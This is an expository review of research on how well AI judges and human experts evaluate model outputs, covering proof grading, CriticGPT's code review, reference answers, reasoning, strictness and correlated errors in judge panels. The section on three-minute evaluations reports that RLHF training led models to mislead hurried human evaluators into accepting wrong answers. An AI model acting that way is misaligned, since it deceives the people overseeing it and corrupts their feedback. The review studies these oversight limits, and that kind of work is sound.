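Disagreement among the experts limits what these comparisons can show. When graders only mark proofs right or wrong, they agree about 90.4% of the time, according to figures Ospanov and colleagues cite from the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of AI-written proofs with human verdicts. Agreement can be much lower on harder material. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) had human experts and an AI judge mark proofs for 11 graduate problems in graph theory. The AI judge disagreed with the humans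 mostly on long-winded or nearly complete proofs. The humans also disagreed with each other, with kappas between pairs ranging from 0.48 to 0.83. A kappa near 0.48 between an AI judge and a mathematician therefore doesn't show that the judge is the one making the mistakes.

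## How well human experts judge the same material

When experts' grades are the standard, as in the proof-grading studies, a study can show how closely an AI judge imitates the experts but not whether it judges better than they do. A second expert makes a partial test possible. If two graders give either/or verdicts, are right with probabilities q and r, and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

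qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

If each item has two possible answers and errors are independent, two experts who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items. An AI judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with either of them on 86%. So a judge that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other may well be more accurate than they are. But shared mistakes also count as agreement, and the experts and the judge are all likely to miss a well-hidden error.

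A better comparison measures people against a standard that doesn't depend on their own judgments, such as a planted bug or a set of unit tests. It also matters who is being tested, because the people in this research range from anonymous volunteers, to skilled people with a few minutes per item, to specialists with hours and a reference solution.

### Programmers looking for planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write reviews that point out problems in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they compared its reviews with those of ordinary ChatGPT and of paid contractors. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and look things up, but they weren't specialists in every task.

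Contractors planted the bugs by editing ChatGPT's answers, and the researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This check should have put AI reviewers at a disadvantage, but ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code.

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why the contractors did poorly, in order of importance: they made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. A reviewer who lists more problems is more likely to include the planted one. The AI reviews also contained many more trivial complaints and invented bugs, so part of the AI lead may come from a greater readiness to report problems. That readiness would lower the true positive rate of a judge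 that had to accept or reject whole programs.

To study bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers, the researchers used answers that a person had already rated poorly and identified a clear problem in. This selection favours people because it leaves out any bug that nobody noticed. In blind comparisons, contractors still preferred CriticGPT's review to a contractor's 63% of the time. That figure reflects the quality of whole reviews, so it isn't a detection rate.

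Other contractors started their reviews from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete. Their reviews beat those of unaided contractors 60% of the time, about as often as CriticGPT's own reviews did. They found more problems than unaided contractors, but no more than CriticGPT alone. Their main contribution was to remove some of the invented and trivial problems from its comments.

In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported one, a contractor read the answer and the criticism, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no criticism marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. This fourfold difference may overstate CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that it had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of the answers,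 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same share that the second raters marked down without its help.

The contractors had the most trouble when they had to pick the working program from two attempts at a difficult competition problem, with 20 minutes and no way to run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and criticism from an early version of the AI reviewer didn't improve it significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect the criticism didn't help because they had used far less computation to produce it than it had taken to find a correct solution.

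These AI results are now outdated, since the models date from 2024 or earlier. The human results are probably less outdated, at least for short programs like these.

### Three minutes per answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured what people accept as correct when they have little time. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each read a question about a long passage, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

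The evaluators judged outputs from each model before and after it was trained to win human approval. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two kinds of training, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Task and training | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | False acceptance, before | False acceptance, after |
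|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't be due to harder questions. The evaluators also didn't make less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

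Random guessing would get half of the two-option reading questions wrong, so these evaluators did at best modestly better than chance, and in one case worse. The time limit probably explains much of this. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. At 250 words a minute, evaluators can read only a fifth of a passage in three minutes, so they rely heavily on the model's own account of it.

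The correct answers to the reading questions also came from people, but each question had three to five of them, with no time limit. The study therefore shows how much worse individuals in a hurry judge this material than a group with time to read, not that people can't judge it. Even three minutes is longer than people often spend when giving crowdsourced feedback. Wen and colleagues point out that this feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on a comparison.

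This study is also dated, as its models had only about seven billion parameters, and the researchers didn't compare the evaluators with an AI judge. It is still useful as a warning about labels. If hurried verdicts like the evaluators' were used as the correct labels, an AI judge that rejected the wrong answers would often be marked as mistaken.

### Experts who check a specific claim

In more recent work on code, an AI reviewer often looks for problems and a programmer decides whether each one is real. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe one such reviewer, which OpenAI uses on all its own code changes. They consider CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use, partly because it was designed for simpler tasks. Their newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, and they tuned it to raise fewer false alarms, accepting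 that it would miss some bugs.

Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This is a rough measure of accuracy, since a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. The rate was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and 53% for changes written by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code. The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so shared mistakes may be part of the reason.

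The known problems came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed. The test leaves out any bug that both the earlier reviewer and the programmers missed, so it can't show whether an expert working alone would have found bugs that the AI didn't. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer being tested also gets no credit for new problems it finds.

Experts can agree almost perfectly when they have evidence to check against. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), an AI judge decided whether a reported security flaw matched the evidence about a known vulnerability. Two PhD students in security separately judged 50 of the same reports without seeing the AI's verdicts. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the AI judge on 48. In the other two cases, the AI judge rejected a match that the students accepted.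 The researchers also checked every match the judge had accepted in the full evaluation and found one false acceptance.

That is an excellent result for an AI judge, but the task is much easier than finding the flaw. Explicit requirements are somewhat harder to check. *ProjDevBench* (2026) had an AI reviewer decide whether software projects broke the stated rules of their assignments. The reviewer agreed with the majority of several human annotators 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.710. The disagreements, about one in seven verdicts, could be the AI's mistakes or the annotators'.

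AI judges can be stricter than human experts. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) compared AI judges with experts who labelled errors in generated code comments. The judges were more reliable when anyone could verify the error from the text, such as when a comment contained runnable code. But they assigned error labels more often than the experts did, especially for comments they considered too generic or lacking in detail. There may be no correct threshold for "too generic", in which case neither side is simply wrong.

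### Two law graduates and 180 pairs of arguments

The problem is most serious when both responses are good. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so competent lawyers could reasonably take either side. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side of each case. Two law graduates then read pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. The six pairings of the four models, across two sides and 15 cases, produced 180 pairs.

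The graduates agreed on 100 of the 180 items, or 55.6%, with a kappa of only 0.116. Two people flipping coins would agree on an average of 90, with a standard deviation of √(180 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 6.7, so they would agree on 100 or more in about 8% of such experiments.

The graduates' disagreement limits how well any AI judge can score. On the 80 pairs where they disagreed, a judge that has to pick a winner always matches exactly one of them. It can match both only on the other 100, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed (100 + 40)/180, or 78%. A judge's score also depends on which graduate it is compared with. A judge that copied one graduate perfectly would score 100% against that graduate and 56%, hardly better than chance, against the other.

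Perhaps each pair does have a better argument and the graduates are just unreliable at finding it. If they are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, the formula for agreement puts their accuracy at two thirds, since (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or 55.6%. The scores of AI judges would then be squeezed into a narrow range:

| How often the AI judge is right | Expected agreement with either graduate |
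|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 67% (as good as the graduates) | 56% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 100% | 67% |

With 180 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so it could be hard to tell a perfect judge from one that is wrong a fifth of the time. Using only the pairs on which the graduates agree would help, but under the same assumptions they would still be wrong on 20% of those pairs.

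Alternatively, many pairs may have no better argument. One graduate may value precedent and the other clarity, and different arguments may persuade different real judges. A single round of verdicts can't separate these explanations. If each graduate judged the same pairs again a month later and mostly repeated the earlier choices, that would suggest the two have stable but different standards. If the choices changed, many of them were probably guesses.

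The graduates' verdicts are somewhat more informative when added up. Both picked GPT-5.1's arguments most often, in 66% and 59% of its comparisons, and the AI judges in the study also found GPT-5.1 the most persuasive. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked it last. Suttle and Lillis infer that the AI judges respond to some features the graduates don't consider important. That may be right, but the AI judges had a different task, which was to decide cases after reading arguments for both sides. One graduate also picked the other three models' arguments almost equally often, at 44% to 49%, which is too close to support a ranking.

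Some disagreements between experts are much easier to resolve. In the same study, two research assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 of the texts and got the same number only once. One consistently found fewer because they had a broader idea of what counts as a single argument. A shared definition would probably remove most of that disagreement, but it's less obvious what definition would settle which of two good arguments is more persuasive.

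### What written standards can and can't settle

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, tried to turn experts' reasoning into written rules. They tested their method, developed at Forum AI, on answers to questions about the news. One set of rules sorts each source an answer cites into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags those under state control.

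Two experts who hadn't helped write the rules applied them to about 150 sources. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for state control. People can evidently apply these rules fairly consistently.

The researchers then built an AI judge on Claude Code, a coding agent, and refined it until it reproduced the experts' labels well. For comparison, they gave Claude Code and Codex a minimal description of the task and had each devise its own rating scale. These unguided agents could look at examples and revise their work once, but had no expert labels. The table shows how well each judge matched the experts' consensus.

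| Judge | Detecting bad sources (kappa) | Ranking sources (correlation) | Rating a response's sources overall (correlation) | Average error in overall rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, expert-guided | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 12.8 |
| Codex, unguided | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 27.6 |
| Claude Code, unguided | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 28.9 |

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model alone can't close the gap. The gap in kappa is far too large to be chance, but it's hard to interpret. The experts count a source as bad if it is commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence, and the unguided agents had to guess that definition. An agent that trusted a company's report on its own sales would lose points for applying a different standard, even if it understood what kind of source the report was.

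The result therefore shows that these agents didn't arrive at the experts' standard by themselves, though they may still be able to apply it well once they have it. A fairer comparison would give an unguided agent the written rules without refining it against expert labels. If its kappa rose close to 0.79, most of the benefit would come from stating the definition. The researchers plan further experiments to separate the contributions of expert input.

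The guided judge also did less well on the overall sourcing of a response than on individual sources. Its correlation with experts on overall sourcing was 0.37, though that was more than twice the unguided agents' figures.

Agreement on a rule doesn't make the rule correct. Under the same team's rules for political neutrality, a response that argues for one side counts as neutral if the user asked for that. Experts applying these rules agreed with an alpha of 0.72. A different panel might decide that one-sided responses are never neutral and apply that rule just as consistently. An AI judge trained on the first panel's labels would then score badly on the second panel's, even though the judge was no worse than before. The researchers accept that expert consensus isn't objective truth and that another panel might produce different labels.

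Their procedure also has a senior expert settle disagreements, so every item gets a single label and contested cases look as certain as clear ones. Keeping both labels and giving an AI judge credit for matching either would make the contested cases worthless as a test. A judge that picked at random would score 72% on the law graduates' pairs, with credit for all 80 disputed pairs and half of the rest. It seems better to score the judge on the agreed cases and check separately whether it identifies the disputed ones as disputed.

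### Who has the advantage

Experts most clearly outperform AI judges when they have time, a detailed standard and a difficult argument to check. Mathematicians marking proofs agreed with one another more closely than AI graders agreed with them, although the comparison treated the mathematicians' own marks as correct. The contractors at OpenAI also reported far fewer nonexistent problems than the AI did. When the standard is a matter of choice, as with news sources, experts have the authority to set it, but that doesn't make them better at applying it.

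By 2024, AI reviewers were better than experienced contractors at finding bugs planted in short programs. AI judges can also nearly match specialists on claims that can be checked against evidence, and they may be more consistent than people when two responses are nearly equal. On Sage's hard pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself less often than people contradicted one another. But when two law graduates can barely agree on which argument is better, a judge isn't necessarily right because it is consistent or agrees with one of them.

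Researchers could learn more about how well experts catch subtle errors by collecting wrong answers from a strong current model, confirming the errors independently, and mixing them with correct answers. Specialists would judge some answers under a ten-minute limit and others with no time limit, and the best AI judges would judge them all. If the specialists did better than the AI judges only without a time limit, their hurried verdicts would be a poor standard for grading AI judges.

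## Experiments that try to improve the judge

Each attempt to improve an AI judge also tests an explanation of its mistakes. If a judge catches more errors when given a reference answer, a trusted solution to compare with the response, it probably lacked the knowledge to find those errors alone. If a panel of judges misses the same errors as a single judge, the single judge's misses aren't random. But few researchers have tried these remedies specifically on wrong answers from strong generators, the errors judges miss most often.

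### Giving the judge the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) introduced BFF-Bench, a set of 160 questions with reference answers written by finance professionals. One question is about how a two-year lease on some telephones affects a business's accounts. Each question and its answer took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answer all 200.

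Experts labelled each of the 1,200 responses three times, and the researchers dropped the 14% that had no clear consensus. Five of the six models then judged whether each remaining response was correct, either with no reference or with their own answer or the human-written answer as a reference. The experts had also marked the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

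| Judge | Right, no reference | Right, own answer | Right, human answer | Wrong, no reference | Wrong, own answer | Wrong, human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

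Without a reference, judges agreed with the experts little more than chance would predict on questions they had got wrong. Giving them a human-written answer as a reference raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81, while giving them their own answer made little difference. The judges therefore needed correct information, not just another text to compare with the response. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already found that models with a reference could judge answers accurately even when they had answered the question wrongly.

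With a human reference, GPT-4o's kappa is higher on the questions it got wrong (0.81) than on those it got right (0.59). Most responses to questions that GPT-4o can answer are probably correct, and that imbalance tends to lower kappa, so the difference probably doesn't mean that GPT-4o judged better on the questions it got wrong.

Human-written references also helped the judges on questions they had answered correctly themselves. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a judge can solve a problem and still miss another model's mistake on it.

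A reference needs to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.46 with no reference. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error. Kappa fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong, so an incorrect reference can be worse than none.

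Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied as references for the 40 maths and reasoning questions, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. They recommend that people at least verify any reference a model has written. But verification helps only if some model can produce a correct answer, and for the hardest questions a person may still have to write it.

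*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares giving a judge a reference answer with giving it background knowledge. On the same 500 items, the judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with neither, 85.2% with the background knowledge and 91.9% with the reference answer. Some of the reference answer's advantage comes from matching, because a correct response repeats the reference. The gain from background knowledge is therefore better evidence that the judge had been missing information.

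References can mislead a judge when many different outputs are acceptable. In the same study, a judge with a reference summary wrongly flagged more of the correct sentences in other summaries, although the increase was significant under only one of two scoring methods. Marking schemes for olympiad proofs also made some graders less accurate, although they helped the strongest ones.

If a task has a single final answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the reference, so no judge is needed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, cites a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500 but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Such checkers often fail because a correct answer is in an unexpected format.

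Reference answers should help judges catch strong generators' errors, since a wrong final answer differs from the reference however convincing its argument is. Krumdick and colleagues didn't test this separately; their results combine responses from all six generators. A direct test would repeat Zhou and colleagues' experiment but give the judges reference answers. If judges fail mainly because they lack knowledge, they should then reject nearly as large a share of a strong generator's wrong answers as of a weak one's.

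### Letting the judge reason for longer

A judge may have the knowledge it needs but answer too quickly to use it. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. They had each model judge pairs of responses with and without reasoning first, and also gave the non-reasoning version several kinds of help. The table shows accuracy for two of the models on difficult chat responses and on reasoning tasks. The last column shows how much computation the 4-billion-parameter model used on the reasoning tasks, relative to its non-reasoning version without help.

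| Help | 1.7B, hard chat | 1.7B, reasoning tasks | 4B, hard chat | 4B, reasoning tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 65.8% | 60.1% | 77.1% | 1.0× |
| Combining repeated verdicts | 45.6% | 65.7% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 3.0× |
| A rubric | 49.7% | 63.4% | 68.9% | 78.5% | 1.3× |
| Seven labelled examples | 52.1% | 66.1% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 8.7× |
| Reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.6% | 74.4% | 70.3% | 85.7% | 1.6× |
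| Reasoning before the verdict | 60.1% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 96.1% | 2.5× |

Reasoning helped most in all four columns, so these judges evidently had some ability they didn't use when they answered immediately. Combining repeated verdicts barely helped, which suggests that most mistakes weren't random. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat even when it reasoned, so reasoning didn't make up for its lack of basic ability.

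A rubric worked better than reasoning on safety questions. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for reasoning. The right verdict on these questions depends on a policy about what a model should refuse, and a judge can't work out the details of a policy it hasn't seen.

RewardBench is now an easy test, so these results don't show that reasoning helps small judges catch a strong generator's errors. JudgeBench provides better evidence, because o3-mini scored about ten points higher on its pairs of GPT-4o answers when it reasoned for longer. But the reasoning judges that Zhou and colleagues tested still missed a larger share of errors from strong generators than from weak ones.

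Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found almost no benefit from extra reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and ten reasoning models judged the answers. Each model used three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judge designs. Raising the effort from low to medium changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 points.

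Their result doesn't contradict the others, because every judge also saw the correct answer. The task was mainly to decide whether two answers matched, which takes much less reasoning than judging whether an unfamiliar answer is right. The researchers also didn't test any judge without reasoning, so their comparison leaves out the step from no reasoning to some, which helped the Qwen3 models most.

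The judges' average accuracy of 96.5% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on an item. All 60 agreed on 429 items, so every judge was automatically marked correct on those, even if they all made the same mistake.

The researchers decided the remaining 47 ambiguous items by hand. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors. Under the rule for agreement, an average of 2 to 12 of these must have been on items where nearly all the designs agreed. The other 9 to 19 were on the ambiguous items, so accuracy on those was between about 60% and 82%. Changing only the model reversed 36.5% of verdicts on the ambiguous items, compared with 17.5% for changing only the prompt and 13.5% for changing only the reasoning effort.

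This experiment did use a strong generator's answers, but it tested how well judges can match them to a known solution, so it doesn't show whether judges can find the errors without one.

### Making the judge stricter

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges that rated single responses without a reference and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most responses looking strong in isolation. Comparing responses directly can reduce the problem, as it did for GPT-5 in Landesberg's study.

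In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, more detailed prompts made the judges stricter but hardly changed their accuracy. With the shortest prompt, 81% of the judges' errors were false acceptances, compared with 52% with the longest. A judge that made 21 errors with each prompt would wrongly accept 17 answers and wrongly reject 4 with the shortest, and wrongly accept 11 and wrongly reject 10 with the longest. In the threshold model, this happens when a judge raises its threshold without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

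Switching to another model can change a judge's strictness even more. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false acceptances under every prompt and effort level. On the items where nearly all designs agreed, all of GPT-5.5's errors were false rejections. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been more lenient because a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the answers.

Judges also differ widely in strictness across studies. Gupta and Joshi conclude that AI verifiers lean towards accepting, and cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. But they also cite AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

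If half of a generator's answers are right, about 29% of the answers that the first verifier accepts will be wrong, compared with 3% for AceMath. But AceMath also rejects nearly two in five correct answers. A developer who can easily generate more answers may still prefer it, but using it to measure a generator's accuracy would badly distort the result.

AceMath's figures are better than strictness alone would produce. Under the threshold model, the first verifier's error rates correspond to a gap of 1.4 standard deviations between its scores for right and wrong answers. If it raised its threshold until only 2% of wrong answers passed, it would accept 26% of correct ones, compared with AceMath's 61%. AceMath may be the better judge, or its test may have been easier, since its wrong answers were synthetic corruptions of correct ones. Planted errors were easier to catch than other errors in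 every study that included both, so AceMath's 2.0% rate of accepting wrong answers is weak evidence of how well it would catch a strong generator's own mistakes.

A judge can also be too strict with answers that a model wrote unprompted. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, an AI judge agreed with human labels on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8% of all answers) and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones (0.9% of all answers). Some of the answers it rejected were factually consistent but lacked detail, and the human raters accepted them.

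Some judges are strict, so a high false acceptance rate isn't inevitable. But these studies don't show that a stricter prompt or threshold helps a judge separate a strong generator's right answers from its wrong ones. Testing that would require measuring the same judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates on weak and strong generators, before and after the judge is made stricter.

### Adding more judges

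If judges made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would correct most of them. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four test sets contain questions about what follows from a short text or what best explains it, and the answer that most of 100 people chose counts as correct. The fourth test set is RewardBench.

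Kohli calculates how many independent votes the panel is worth. For each judge, every item gets a 1 if the judge was wrong and a 0 if it was right. The correlation φ between two judges' lists is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. With k judges and an average correlation φ̄, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄).

The formula, which comes from survey statistics, gives the number of independent measurements whose average would have as much random variation as the average of k equally correlated ones. On the first test set, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

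| Test set | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge | Predicted accuracy of an independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was no more accurate than its best member. It still has some value, because a developer may not know in advance which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would be on average.

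The shared errors also make agreement a poor sign of accuracy. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

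Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any two judges, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Reasoning may lead different models to the same wrong conclusion.

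In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether decision models, which assign a probability to each permitted answer and write no text, make different mistakes from language models. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on rubrics for essays, dialogues and other texts. For each decision model, they collected the 84 wrong ratings it was most confident about.

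The three language models gave 252 verdicts on the Decider's confident errors and repeated its wrong answer in 218 (86.5%). If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated it in about 47.9%. For Jev, the figures were 96.0% and 50.3%. Each company's more expensive model also mostly repeated the same errors, and no panel was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

Many of these shared errors may be disagreements about how to apply a rating scale. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of those items. Jev and the language models also gave lower ratings than people on most of the scales, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that weren't in the rubric. But the judges sometimes repeated errors on items where the raters had all agreed, so conventions for borderline cases can't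 explain all of the errors.

Panels have done better at numerical ratings. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three models' ratings of how positive or toxic a sentence was, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35% to 37%. Some models rated consistently too high and others too low, so averaging cancelled out part of the error. It can't do that when every judge accepts the same wrong answer.

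In a comparison of 27 models on German exam scripts, combining three models' marks also raised agreement with examiners, by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa over the best of the three. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *GPBAM*, a benchmark of 81 German law exam cases, and therefore used the median mark of three open-weight judges, all of which saw the reference solution.

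The judges did far worse on the exam than the best generator, Claude Opus 5. The panel gave them between 30 and 44 points out of 100, and gave Opus about 76. The judges disagreed widely about Opus, giving it average scores of 70, 74 and 90, but they were never more than 4.6 points apart on the four weakest generators.

Judges have little room to disagree about work that deserves almost nothing, so this is weak evidence that strong work is harder to judge. Mistral Large ranked fifth of 32 generators, with about half of Opus's score. The judges' averages for it were 31, 39 and 46, which is a wider spread than for Opus in proportion to the score. Using the median keeps one unusually generous judge from deciding the result, but without expert marks for these essays, it can't show which judge was right.

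None of these panel studies tests errors made by strong generators separately. The closest evidence is from Iyengar, who found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 passed at least six of eight judges. A panel vote can't remove such errors, whether the generator is strong or weak.

More sophisticated voting doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli tried estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes and weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of a panel of independent judges.

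A developer can instead have people label a sample of responses and use those labels to correct the judge's average score for a generator. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when the judge is no more capable than the generator, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. If measuring a generator's accuracy to a given precision took 1,000 expert labels without a judge, it would still take at least 500 with one.
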